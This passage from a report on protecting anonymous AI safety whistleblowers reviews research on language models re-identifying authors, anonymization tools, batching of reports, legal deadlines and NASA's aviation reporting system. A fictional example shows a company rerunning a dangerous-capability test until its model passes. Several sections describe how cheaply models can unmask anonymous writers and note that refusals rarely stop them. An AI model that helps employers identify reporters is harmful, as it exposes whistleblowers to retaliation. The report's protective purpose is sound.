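Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, rewrite only the risky passages. Their method, AURA, masks these passages and has a language model write several candidate replacements for each. They tried it on 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an earlier attack had apparently identified. Language models with web search identified 0 to 7 of the speakers, depending on the model, when the transcripts had been treated with the best versions of AURA, compared with 26 to 40 when they had been treated with Presidio. By their measure, AURA kept 72 to 76 percent of the usable detail. Human raters judged 86.9 percent of the rewritten passages they saw to be faithful to the original, so an editor would still need to find and correct roughly one in eight.

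Heavier rewriting is not always safer. In an example from *I Am No One* (2026), which deals with disguising an author's style, two older methods each reduced a long blog post to a single sentence, and one of them still gave the author away. A rewrite that targeted the author's stylistic habits kept all the content and avoided identification. A safety report with attachments may also be too long to sanitize in one pass. *Privasis* (2026) found that even the most capable language models struggle to sanitize long records, so its method splits them into pieces and handles each one separately.

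None of these researchers tested their methods on safety reports from inside a company. The distinction Shen and colleagues make is probably the most useful for this purpose, and a reporter can apply it by hand.

### The fictional report at three levels

In the fictional example, a developer repeated a test for a dangerous capability until the model passed. Suppose that "Lockpick" is the internal name of the test, that a higher score means a more dangerous model, and that one of the six people at the meeting writes this:

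> At the evals sync on Tuesday 12 May, the head of testing told us to keep rerunning Lockpick until it passed. The first run scored 61, above our limit of 50. We removed the scratchpad and cut the retries, and the fifth run scored 47, which is the number in the launch deck.

(A scratchpad lets the model make notes while it works, and retries give it more attempts, so a model without them will tend to score lower.) Only the six who attended could have written this. The next version could come from any of the 40 people who can see the results:

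> The company plans to release a model this summer. It tested the model for a dangerous capability, and the first result was above the threshold at which the company has promised to hold a model back. It then changed the test settings and repeated the test several times until a result fell below the threshold. It is using that result to support the release. The logs of all runs, with the settings for each, would confirm this.

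The last version could come from any of the 400 who know that the company runs such tests:

> The company's tests for dangerous capabilities may not be strict enough. The results can depend heavily on how the tests are set up.

The table applies the four questions about usefulness to each version.

| Question | 6 possible authors | 40 possible authors | 400 possible authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law or commitment is at issue? | Clear only to someone who knows what "our line" means | The promise to hold back a model above the threshold | Something about testing |
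| Can the recipient verify the claim? | Yes, including who gave the instruction | Yes, from the logs | No |
| Can the recipient act in time? | Only if they know which launch it is | Yes, before the summer release | No |
| Can the recipient compare it with other reports? | Hardly, since "Lockpick" means nothing at another company | Yes | Only as one more complaint about testing |

The second version protects the reporter much more than the first, and for an outsider it is still better on three of the four questions. The first version has many details that help a colleague recognize the event without helping a regulator understand it.

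The second version keeps the details on which the concern depends: the threshold, the first result above it, the repetition with changed settings, and the use of the last result to justify the release. Removing any one of these would undermine the complaint or turn it into a different one. For example, a company may repeat a test for good reasons, and that is not a concern if it reports all the results.

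The meeting, its date, the name of the test and the jargon mostly serve to identify the author. Only some teams may say "went green" or "evals sync", and "told us" shows that the author was at the meeting. The second version drops these details or replaces them with ordinary words. The date was useful for showing that the matter is urgent, but the planned release does this better. If the whole staff knows about the release, mentioning it doesn't help identify the reporter.

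The exact scores and the names of the settings are harder to classify. They would help a recipient check the claim, but the recipient can get them from the logs. If the report includes them, a reader may infer that the reporter saw the results directly rather than heard about them from a colleague. The reporter is protected partly by the possibility that they only heard about the results, so it seems better to leave these details out.

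One real loss remains, which is the instruction to continue until the test "went green". The company could reply that the first settings were faulty and that it repeated the test to correct them. The logs would show what changed but perhaps not why. The recipient can ask for the reasons that staff recorded at the time, but if there are none, only the people at the meeting can say what the head of testing wanted. A regulator that has to prove intent may eventually need that account, while one that only wants the company to repeat the test properly can do without it. (The reporter could also give different recipients different versions.)

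The reporter should then check that each sentence in the new version must be true if the original is true. "Several times" passes this check because the company repeated the test four times, but "The company concealed a failed test" fails because nothing in the original shows concealment. The statement about the company's promise explains what "our line" means, which is new information, so an editor at the intake body should ask the reporter before adding it.

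The third version passes the same check and is far safer, but almost nobody could act on it. A reporter who thinks 40 possible authors are too few would gain little by sending the third version, and may do better to send the second at a safer time.

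## Testing rewritten reports against language models

The version of the fictional report that 40 people could have written is about 80 words long and contains no names, exact dates or jargon. A language model might still identify its author, even if an editor would call the report anonymous, because the model can compare the remaining details with far more material than an editor has time to read. Researchers have spent much of 2026 measuring how well models can identify people this way. They studied forum posts, interviews and medical notes, so only some of their results apply to safety reports.

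### Identifying people from public information

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people who had themselves linked those profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the accounts, then had a program built on language models try to find each person's account. When set so that 90 percent of its guesses were correct, the program found the right account among 1,000 for 68 percent of the people. With 89,000 accounts to choose from, it still found the right one for 55 percent. An older statistical method did so for 0.1 percent.

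People who link their own accounts may not care much about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues say their figures may overestimate success against people who care more. Success also depends on the amount of text. In another test, the program tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film community with their comments in others, among 9,781 users. It found 3 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

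Interviews about work are closer to a safety report. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their jobs, after removing some identifying details. The interviewees included 125 scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, then used a language model to search the web for it, so the candidates were everyone who had work published online. Li matched six of the 24 interviews to specific publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author, but a paper with several authors only showed that the interviewee was probably one of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. Neither result could be checked against an answer key, so the researchers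 had to judge the matches by hand.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. By Li's account, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. An intake body that edits reports should tell reporters in advance whether the edits are a courtesy or a privacy safeguard.

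Several of the scientists had revealed their projects bit by bit, in answers to follow-up questions. An intake body that questions a reporter can cause the same problem, so it needs to check the whole exchange for identifying details and not just each answer.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched the whole collection of 1,250 interviews and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. To test models on interviews whose subjects were known, they then generated 822 synthetic ones from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The best models identified about 48 percent of these people by searching the web. Three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 percent without searching, from what they had learned in training. Everyone in the test had a public web page, so the figures don't describe the average person.

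Wen and Li also tried several ways of protecting 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The table gives the average success rate across 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Treatment of the interviews | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and similar terms | 62% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Paraphrasing the passages that a trained model marked as revealing | 48% |
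| Deleting those passages | 35% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% |

Masking names did little to hide the speakers because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time. Even after masking, at least one model identified the speaker in 85 percent of the interviews. False details worked best on average, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. A reporter who changes facts as a disguise could therefore ruin the report and still be identified.

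### What anonymization tools leave behind

Krčo and colleagues compared 12 anonymization tools on invented texts, such as transcripts of meetings and doctor's appointments. They took the main characteristics of 100 people from US census data, so the pool of candidates is the whole US population. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a telephone number, and five indirect ones, such as an occupation or a date of birth. The table shows how often a language model could still re-identify the person after some of these tools had anonymized the text.

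| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in an unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt written by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, given a full list of what to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given a third of that list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

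Azure did well partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 was better at removing plainly stated details while keeping harmless text, but no tool helped much with implied details, which are often the main problem in a safety report. The attacker was also GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so a current model would probably recover more.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to a reporter. They show a method in which a model guesses facts about the person, rewrites the text to hide the clues that revealed those facts, and repeats. This method was by far the best when given a complete list of the characteristics to hide, but mediocre when given only some of them. For a safety report, only someone who knows the company can draw up the complete list.

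*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested an observer who already had some private knowledge. The study used patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Its simulated observer started with three random facts about a patient and used them to pick a record out of the whole sanitized collection. The researchers then measured how much of the original record the observer could learn from it. The observer could learn 74 percent after treatment with Azure and 85 percent when nobody had sanitized the records, so the tool had achieved very little. The observer found the right record 79 percent of the time after treatment, compared with 92 percent without it.

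Differential privacy offers a better guarantee in principle. It adds random noise so that the output would be nearly as likely if any one person's record had been missing. When Xin and colleagues generated artificial patient records this way, even a loose privacy setting hid about 90 percent of the information, compared with 52 percent for the same technique without noise. But the records had become useless. A model that used them got 42 percent of the exam questions right, while a model with no patient record got 44 percent. One record was also inconsistent, describing a patient "in good general health" who had tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

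Other methods apply the noise word by word to a single text. Li and colleagues, who developed the rewriting method AURA, tested one of these on their 53 identifiable interviews. At the strictest setting, nobody was identifiable, but none of the usable detail survived. At the loosest setting, 59 percent of the detail survived, and models identified between 4 and 10 of the speakers. AURA did better on both counts, although it offers no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, where no single record matters much, but the recipient of a safety report needs the single record.

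### Style and knowledge

Rewriting hides a person's writing style fairly well, as Staufer and colleagues' test with film reviews showed. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that ordinary paraphrasing may preserve an author's style. Researchers have therefore developed methods that target style. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes one that moves each student's text toward the average style of a group of writers. This made it harder for attribution programs to identify the author, with the largest effect on the strongest program.

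Rewriting cannot hide what the author knows unless it removes facts. When Desai and colleagues paraphrased research papers, a model's success at naming an author fell only from 35 to 31 percent, a much smaller drop than for peer reviews. Much of what identifies a paper's author is evidently the work itself. In another test, the researchers gave a model some information about each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, without asking who wrote the paper. With five keywords, it named one of the authors for 12 percent of the papers. With the title and abstract, it did so for 53 percent. When the researchers gave it the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it succeeded for 76 percent.

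Wen and Li's results point the same way, since deleting the revealing passages protected the speakers better than paraphrasing them.

In the fictional report, perfectly disguising the author's style would still leave the first result, the changed settings and the repeated runs in the text. The same 40 people could see those results, so the disguise would make it harder to tell them apart but would not enlarge the group of possible authors.

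### What an employer could do with the same models

A stranger who reads the fictional report has little to search for, because no web page connects an unpublished safety test with a name. Search was the harder step in Wen and Li's tests. Even the best search found the right person's name for only 53 percent of the interviews, but once the name had appeared in the results, the models identified that person 91 percent of the time. This protection may not last, because the company could later publish its test results, or a lawsuit could make them public. Li notes that interviews about unfinished papers become easier to match when the papers appear.

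An employer starts from a much better position than someone searching the internet. Choosing one person out of 89,000 takes about 16 bits of information, while choosing one out of 40 takes about 5. Lermen and colleagues note that most of their tests assume the right person is somewhere in the pool. That assumption makes the task easier than a real internet search, but it is realistic for a company that can list everyone with access to a file.

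Desai and colleagues tested how much a list of candidates helps a model identify anonymous writers. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 unpublished anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The model named the right reviewer for 55 percent of a sample of 2,000 reviews. When it also had the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it was right for 76 percent. The maximum was 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model recognized people from their published writing and failed with those it did not know. Many safety researchers at AI developers publish papers, and their employers also have their internal messages.

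Even a weak clue from style can help identify a report's author when few people could have written it. Suppose a model rates the wording of a report as ten times as typical of one employee as of each of the others, and the company had no earlier reason to suspect anyone. The probability that this employee is the author would be about 0.3 percent among 3,000 staff, 20 percent among the 40 who could see the results, and 67 percent among the six who attended the meeting. Disguising the style is therefore still worthwhile after the facts have narrowed the list of possible authors.

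A short report, however, gives a model little evidence of style. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14 percent of published stories under 500 words and 43 percent of those over 4,000. The fictional report is much shorter than any of these, and an editor would already have removed its most distinctive phrases. None of these studies combined an 80-word text with a list of 40 colleagues and an employer's own files. It seems likely that style alone would rarely identify the reporter, and that access logs and calendars would be more useful.

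A company could do all of this without a language model. Lermen and colleagues argue that these models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator and that the main difference is cost. In their tests with web search, the cost was between one and four dollars per person. An employer that would once have investigated only a very damaging report could now afford to investigate every one. Refusals are only a small obstacle, since the models in Desai and colleagues' main tests refused fewer than 2 percent of requests, and an AI developer can change how its own models respond.

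Cheap searches can also produce wrong answers. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model did not choose it. In 82 percent of these cases, it named someone else.

An employer can also keep a report and try again to identify who wrote it when a better model is available. Fable 5.2 identified the accounts behind 31 percent of a set of Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

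### Using a model to check a draft

A reporter can use the same abilities before sending a report. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) includes a case in which a model helped with a complaint about an event. The complainant had attended under their real name and was objecting to specific problems, including the scoring and a failed livestream. The model recommended signing only in private, because these details could let the organizers identify the complainant even behind an "anonymous" signature.

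AURA can help in a similar way. It marks the risky passages before it rewrites them, and Li and colleagues suggest that an editor could stop there and rewrite them by hand. This seems the better use for a safety report, because the model then cannot add false facts. A fairly small model may be enough for a first check. Wen and Li trained one to mark revealing passages, and it found about half of those that a larger model had marked using records from earlier attacks. Deleting the passages the small model marked protected the speakers far better than masking names.

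Asking a chatbot to anonymize the text works less well. In Li and colleagues' tests, a short request left 11 to 18 of the 53 speakers identifiable, depending on the attacking model. A detailed request that also listed what to preserve left 23 to 33 identifiable.

It is more useful to ask the model which details suggest where the author works, what they saw and when they saw it. The reporter can then note who else knows each detail and decide what to cut. Afterwards, they can give the model only the edited text in a new session to check what a reader might still infer. For the fictional report, a model might point out that the author seems to have followed the whole series of runs. It could not take into account that 40 people have access to the results, or that one of them had already complained about the testing. If the model finds nothing, that is only weak reassurance. Xin and colleagues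 likewise warn that their own test can reveal a leak but cannot guarantee that a text is safe.

Testing a draft can also create new evidence of who wrote the report. The draft contains the details that the reporter wants to remove, and a service that keeps logs may store it with the time and the name on the account. Desai and colleagues noticed in an early run that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address when it named the author of a text. An employee of an AI developer could use a competitor's chatbot instead of the employer's, but the competitor would then hold any record.

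*SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a program that replaces personal details with substitutes before a message goes to an outside model. In a trial of 100 messages, Claude could not recover any of the original details. But replacing names and numbers does not hide the events in a report, such as a company repeating a safety test until it passed.

Running a model offline on a personal computer avoids these logs. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) reports on an offline model that disguised an author's style by writing as a random character, but the rewritten text often began with the character's life story, which a reporter would have to delete. It is less clear which offline set-up is best for finding revealing details. AURA works well with models small enough to run locally, but in Li and colleagues' tests an online model with web search first listed the details to hide. A reporter keeping the draft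 offline would have to make much of that list from their own knowledge of the company.

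## Delaying and batching reports

Waiting can also protect a reporter without removing anything from the report. Delay weakens the link between a report and recent events, such as a meeting or the opening of a file, and gives more people time to learn the facts. An intake body can add protection by batching, which means holding several reports and releasing them together, so that the release date reveals little about when any one arrived.

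### What waiting changes

Suppose that two days after the meeting, the reporter in the fictional example sends the version that 40 people could have written. Management remembers the meeting and considers each of the six people who attended five times as likely to be the author as each of the other 34. Together, the six then carry 47 percent of the suspicion, and the effective size of the anonymity set is about 30. If the same report arrives three months later and nothing connects it with the meeting, the six carry 15 percent and the effective size is 40.

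Berendt and Schiffner point out that someone who knows the exact time of a report and who was at work then can rule employees in or out. Browser cookies may also reveal that somebody had the evidence open in one window and the reporting site in another. An outside intake body can hide the exact time from the employer, but only the reporter can wait between reading a file and reporting it.

The spread of knowledge during the delay can help more. At first, only the six people at the meeting know that the head of testing told staff to repeat the test until it passed. Suppose that four weeks later the company sends an internal write-up of the launch decision to all 40 people who can see the results, and that it mentions this instruction. The number of people who could have reported the instruction rises from 6 to 40. A report sent after that can include the instruction, which was the only useful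 fact that the generalized version had to leave out.

The reporter can use only what the write-up contains, since any other remark from the meeting would still point to the six. The employer must also have no reason to think the report predates the write-up. If it learns that the intake body received the report in May, it will suspect the six again. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that observers never forget what they have seen, so someone who has already complained to a manager about the instruction gains little from the write-up.

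Waiting does not always make a reporter harder to identify. An access log may still show in September who opened a file in May, even if managers have forgotten. And if the company tells no one beyond the people already cleared for the matter, a report with six possible authors may still have six a year later. A reporter often knows whether a wider announcement is coming but rarely knows how long the company keeps its logs, so it is safer to assume that it keeps them.

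### How a batch hides the time of arrival

The idea of batching comes from research on email. Encryption hides a message's contents, but someone watching the network can still see one person send a message and another receive one shortly afterwards. Chaum (1981), in *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms*, proposed passing messages through a computer called a mix. Senders encrypt their messages for the mix and make them all the same size. The mix collects a batch, discards duplicates, and removes a layer of encryption so that each message looks different from when it arrived. It then sends the messages out in alphabetical order. If ten people each send a message, an observer can see ten messages leave the mix but cannot tell who sent which.

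For safety reports, the intake body acts as the mix. The observer is an employer that can see some reports arrive, perhaps by checking its network logs and finding that an employee visited the intake body's website on Tuesday. The intake body can follow Chaum's design by putting reports into a common form of similar length and releasing them in an order unrelated to their arrival. It also has to remove phrases such as "last week". NASA's confidential reporting system for railways removes dates and times from reports for a similar reason, according to its newsletter *Inside the Rail*.

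Later designs differ mainly in what triggers the release. *From a Trickle to a Flood* (Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, 2002) compares several of these designs.

A threshold mix collects messages until it has a set number, n, and then sends them all. If each comes from a different person, an observer learns only that a given message came from one of n senders. But a message may wait indefinitely if too few others arrive.

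A timed mix sends whatever it has collected at fixed intervals, such as once a month. No message waits longer than one interval, but an observer may find only one message in the batch. Serjantov and colleagues recommend threshold mixes for a spy in a hostile country, for whom discovery is worse than delay. They recommend timed mixes where prompt delivery is essential and anonymity is a bonus. A safety reporter may need both prompt delivery and anonymity.

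A pool mix adds new messages to a pool of older ones. When n new messages have arrived, it picks n at random from everything it holds, sends those and keeps the rest. The observer cannot be sure that a message arrived since the last release, because it may have been in the pool for several rounds. With 100 new messages per round and 60 kept back, a message stays for 1.6 rounds on average. (The relay with which Serjantov and Danezis showed that counting possible senders can mislead was a mix of this kind.)

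An operator can also combine a date with a minimum number of messages. If either condition is enough to trigger a release, a message may still come out alone. If the operator requires both, a message always comes out with others, but it may again wait indefinitely.

A batch protects nobody if the observer wrote the other messages in it. An employer that had submitted nine of the ten reports in a batch would recognize its own and know that the tenth was real. A pool makes this attack harder and its result less certain, because the pool may still hold other people's older messages, but it does not rule the attack out. On an open network, requiring senders to prove who they are would defeat the purpose of the mix, but a confidential intake body knows its reporters and can count only reports from people it believes to be genuine and separate. Counting separate people also matters when there is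 no attack, because a batch of ten reports offers less cover if one person wrote half of them.

Chaum also suggested dummy messages, so that an observer cannot tell when somebody sends a real one. Reporting software could send empty messages to the intake body at regular intervals, and the intake body would discard them. It would be a bad idea for the intake body to send out invented reports, because investigators would waste time on them and might falsely accuse someone.

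Reporters have to trust any system that holds their reports not to suppress them. Serjantov and colleagues note that letting a mix hold messages for an unpredictable time protects senders if the mix is honest, but lets a dishonest mix manipulate the traffic. In Chaum's system, senders can get signed receipts and the mix signs every batch, so a sender with a receipt can prove that the mix never released a message. An intake body could likewise give each reporter a receipt with a latest release date, although the receipt would endanger the reporter if the employer found it.

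### Batching two reports a month

Email networks carry enough traffic to fill a batch quickly, while an intake body for AI safety reports may receive very few. Suppose it gets two a month and releases them in batches of ten. The first report in a batch has to wait for nine more, which takes 4.5 months on average, and the tenth does not wait at all. The average report therefore waits 2.25 months. Serjantov and colleagues' formula gives the same result, with r as the number of arrivals per month:

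average wait = (n − 1) / 2r = 9 / 4 = 2.25 months

These are averages. If reports arrive at random, the first one in a batch waits more than six months about 16 percent of the time.

Releasing reports at the end of every month cuts the average wait to half a month, but some reports will be released alone. If reports arrive at random, at an average of two a month, the chance that no other report arrives in the same month as a given one is e⁻², or 13.5 percent. Another 27 percent of reports share the batch with only one other. Serjantov and colleagues likewise observe that low traffic can leave a message exposed in a timed mix, even without an attack.

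The table compares five possible rules at this volume.

| Release rule | Average wait | Reports released together |
|---|---|---|
| When ten have arrived | 2.25 months | Always 10 |
| Every month | 0.5 months | 13.5% of reports come out alone |
| Every three months | 1.5 months | 0.2% of reports come out alone |
| Every month, if at least three are waiting | 0.8 months | At least 3 |
| Two picked at random whenever five are waiting | 1.75 months | 2, either of which may have arrived much earlier |

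The last rule is a small pool mix. After it has run for a while, and if every report comes from a different person, its effective anonymity set size is about 10.8. This is slightly better than the batch of ten, and the average wait is shorter. But the people who sent the two most recent reports each have a 20 percent probability of having written a given released report, compared with 10 percent for everyone in a batch of ten. The random choice also leaves about 8 percent of reports waiting after five releases, or roughly five months. An intake body would struggle to explain to a reporter why a random draw had delayed an important warning for months.

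A monthly release with a minimum of three reports seems the most practical of these rules, if the intake body also sets a deadline for each report. If the deadline arrives before the other reports do, the reporter can decide whether to go ahead without them.

Batching would delay reports less if there were more of them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects AI incidents to become more frequent. If safety reports rose with them to ten a month, a batch of ten would delay the average report by only two weeks.

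Batches protect occasional reporters better than regular ones. *Practical Traffic Analysis* (Mathewson and Dingledine, 2005) shows that an observer who watches many batches of email can work out whom a person regularly writes to, even if each batch hides the individual messages. An employer could similarly notice that one employee visits the intake body's website in every month that ends with a report about the same team.

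### What a batch cannot hide

All these numbers measure how well a batch hides which arrival led to which report, not who could have known the contents. If the fictional report comes out with nine others from nine other companies, its text still fits only 40 people at this company, because none of the other nine reporters could have seen the test results. Even ten reports from the same company would not help much if the other nine concerned unrelated matters.

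Batching therefore helps most when a report is so general that its timing would be the best clue to which event it describes. In a quarterly batch, a vague complaint about testing could refer to any test in the past three months or earlier. If the report says that the first result was above the threshold and that the company changed the settings, management knows which test it concerns no matter when it arrives. Even then, delay can make the six people at the meeting less conspicuous among the 40.

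For specific reports, it may be better for an intake body to hold a fact until enough people know it than until a set date. CIRAS's *Speak up safely* describes a related rule at a confidential hotline for British and Irish transport workers, which mentions a location only if enough staff work there to hide the reporter. The intake body could also release the fact once somebody else submits a matching report, as in an information escrow.

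### Schedules already in use

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report from 1 January 2027 with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The office may pass individual reports to other authorities in the meantime, so the schedule delays the summary but not the response. This is sensible, because a year is a long time to wait to deal with a dangerous model but a fairly short time to wait for information about patterns.

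Another part of the law requires large developers to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that they do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The requirement is meant for oversight, not anonymity, but the routine schedule also means that a summary's arrival doesn't suggest something has just happened.

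Organizational ombudsmen, who hear employees' concerns in confidence, also publish at intervals. In its best-practice guide, the International Ombudsman Association (IOA, 2009) recommends periodic reports that summarize the ombudsman's activities, the problems identified and suggested changes, without exposing anyone who came forward. Such summaries are a good way to show that several people have raised the same problem, but a poor way to stop a particular product launch.

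### What the delay costs

In the fictional example, the meeting took place on 12 May and the company plans to release the model in the summer. Waiting for the internal write-up would delay the report until 9 June, which may leave time to act. Waiting for a batch of ten would delay it until late July on average, or until late September if it were the first report in the batch. By then the model would be in use, and a regulator could ask the company to withdraw it but could no longer prevent the release.

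Delay can also weaken the evidence, because the company may delete the test logs, staff who remember why the settings were changed may leave, and the reporter's own memory will fade. It is therefore better to write the report at once and delay only its release. If the intake body holds the report in the meantime, it can judge the report's urgency. The reporter may also lose legal options by waiting, and IOA advises ombudsmen to remind people who choose an informal approach that formal ones may have time limits.

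The law requires companies to report much faster. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The average wait in a batch of ten, about 68 days, is more than four times the 15-day limit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to METR (2026). Illinois has also adopted a 72-hour limit, with a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

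These deadlines apply to developers, not to employees or intake bodies, and start only when the developer discovers what the law counts as a critical safety incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026. A test that a company repeats until its model passes may fall outside the law too. The deadlines are still a useful guide to how quickly legislators think somebody should hear about serious danger, and an intake body needs a very good reason to hold a report of such danger for months.

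### Sorting reports by urgency

An intake body can vary the waiting period between reports by asking each reporter at the start what will happen if nobody acts, and by when. The answers suggest three ways to handle a report.

1. If people may soon come to serious harm, the intake body sends a general warning at once to somebody who can prevent it. The details follow later, unless the recipient needs them to act.
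2. If the harm depends on a known event, such as the release of a model, the intake body works backwards from that date. A regulator that needs three weeks to obtain and check the test logs must have the report at least three weeks before the release. Any time left before then is available for waiting.
3. If nothing depends on a date, the report can wait for the next batch or until more people know the facts. Many concerns about general practice belong here.

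*Trust but Verify* lists the triage of information about AI incidents among the choices California faces in implementing its law. The law already lets developers report in two stages. The first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more. NASA likewise sends urgent alerts separately from its slower publications.

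In the fictional example, suppose the company moves the release forward to next week. The intake body could send the regulator this warning on the same day:

> The company may be about to release a model whose first result on a dangerous-capability test was above the company's own threshold. Please obtain the results of all runs before the release.

Any of the 40 people who can see the results could have written this first message, and it gives the regulator something specific to request. The reporter can send the changed settings in a second message and hold the instruction from the head of testing until the write-up.

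A fast warning shows that somebody reported the matter this week, and delaying later messages can't undo that. The warning must therefore contain only what a reasonably large group knows on the day it goes out. If only the six people at the meeting knew about the first result, even this short warning would point to them. The later messages can also narrow the group if the employer connects them with the warning.

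IOA recommends even less detail when an ombudsman passes an allegation of wrongdoing to a manager with the employee's permission. The ombudsman should describe the allegation in general terms, without names, dates or events, and say that it is unconfirmed. Rowe (2023), in *Consider Generic Options When Complainants and Bystanders Are Fearful*, also recommends raising an issue without naming anyone, so that the organization can deal with the problem and not the individuals. This works well if a manager can fix a general practice, but a regulator with one week before a release needs to know at least which model and which kind of test to look at.

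The decision to send a general warning quickly is separate from the decision to reveal the reporter's identity, which needs a much higher threshold. IOA allows an ombudsman to break confidentiality without permission only if there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm and no other reasonable option. It recommends interpreting this exception narrowly, for instance as a risk to human life, and listing the qualifying events in the office's charter. An AI intake body could publish a similar list so that, before making contact, reporters know when it might break confidentiality without their consent.

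## How confidential reporting systems de-identify reports

Airlines, railroads and hospitals have collected safety reports confidentially for decades, so there is much experience editing them. The best-known system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

ASRS grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots about the mistake, but no system existed for telling pilots at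 other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview by the pilots' association AOPA with former ASRS director Linda Connell. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that somebody else had to receive the reports. NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976.

### A report's path through ASRS

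Suppose a first officer descends too early because a chart is confusing, and decides to report it. A strip at the top of the form is for the officer's name, address and telephone numbers, and the rest is for describing what happened.

ASRS stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. NASA doesn't let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

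ASRS analysts look for urgent hazards first. If a report reveals one, such as an incorrect chart, ASRS removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can correct it. ASRS cannot order a fix, but its alerts often lead to one. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. By April 2026, ASRS had issued more than 8,150 alerts.

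A captain and a controller may both report the same descent, so analysts combine reports about one event into a single record. They also choose which reports to analyze in full. An analyst assigns standard categories to each selected report and may telephone the reporter to clarify details.

That call has to come before ASRS returns the strip. The reporter gets the date-stamped strip as proof of having reported, and ASRS keeps no copy. The record goes into a public database after a final check, and the staff destroy the original report.

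NASA holds the reporter's name until it returns the identification strip. An earlier version of the program's rules, FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, gave 72 hours as the expected time for de-identification if the analyst had no questions. The current version, FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), requires only that de-identification be timely.

The analysts edit each narrative by hand. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, describes this as case-by-case work that takes operational expertise, because the editor has to protect people while keeping the details that matter for safety. The analysts remove the names of people and companies, make dates and times less exact, and often refer to airports as "ZZZ".

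Analysts now keep some details they used to cut. According to the FAA, ASRS removed the aircraft's make and model until 1995. Thousands of pilots may fly a common model, so naming it usually reveals almost nothing about who sent the report. In Hooey's example of how useful such details can be, a pilot reported that the wings had oscillated in light turbulence on an aircraft with after-market winglets (upturned wing tips). The FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal review. If analysts had removed the mention of winglets, the FAA would have had little to search for.

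NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, flight attendants 1,302 and mechanics 260. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the annual volume at about 126,000 reports and the processing cost at about $3 million, so each report costs roughly $24 to process.

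### What the record of no breaches covers

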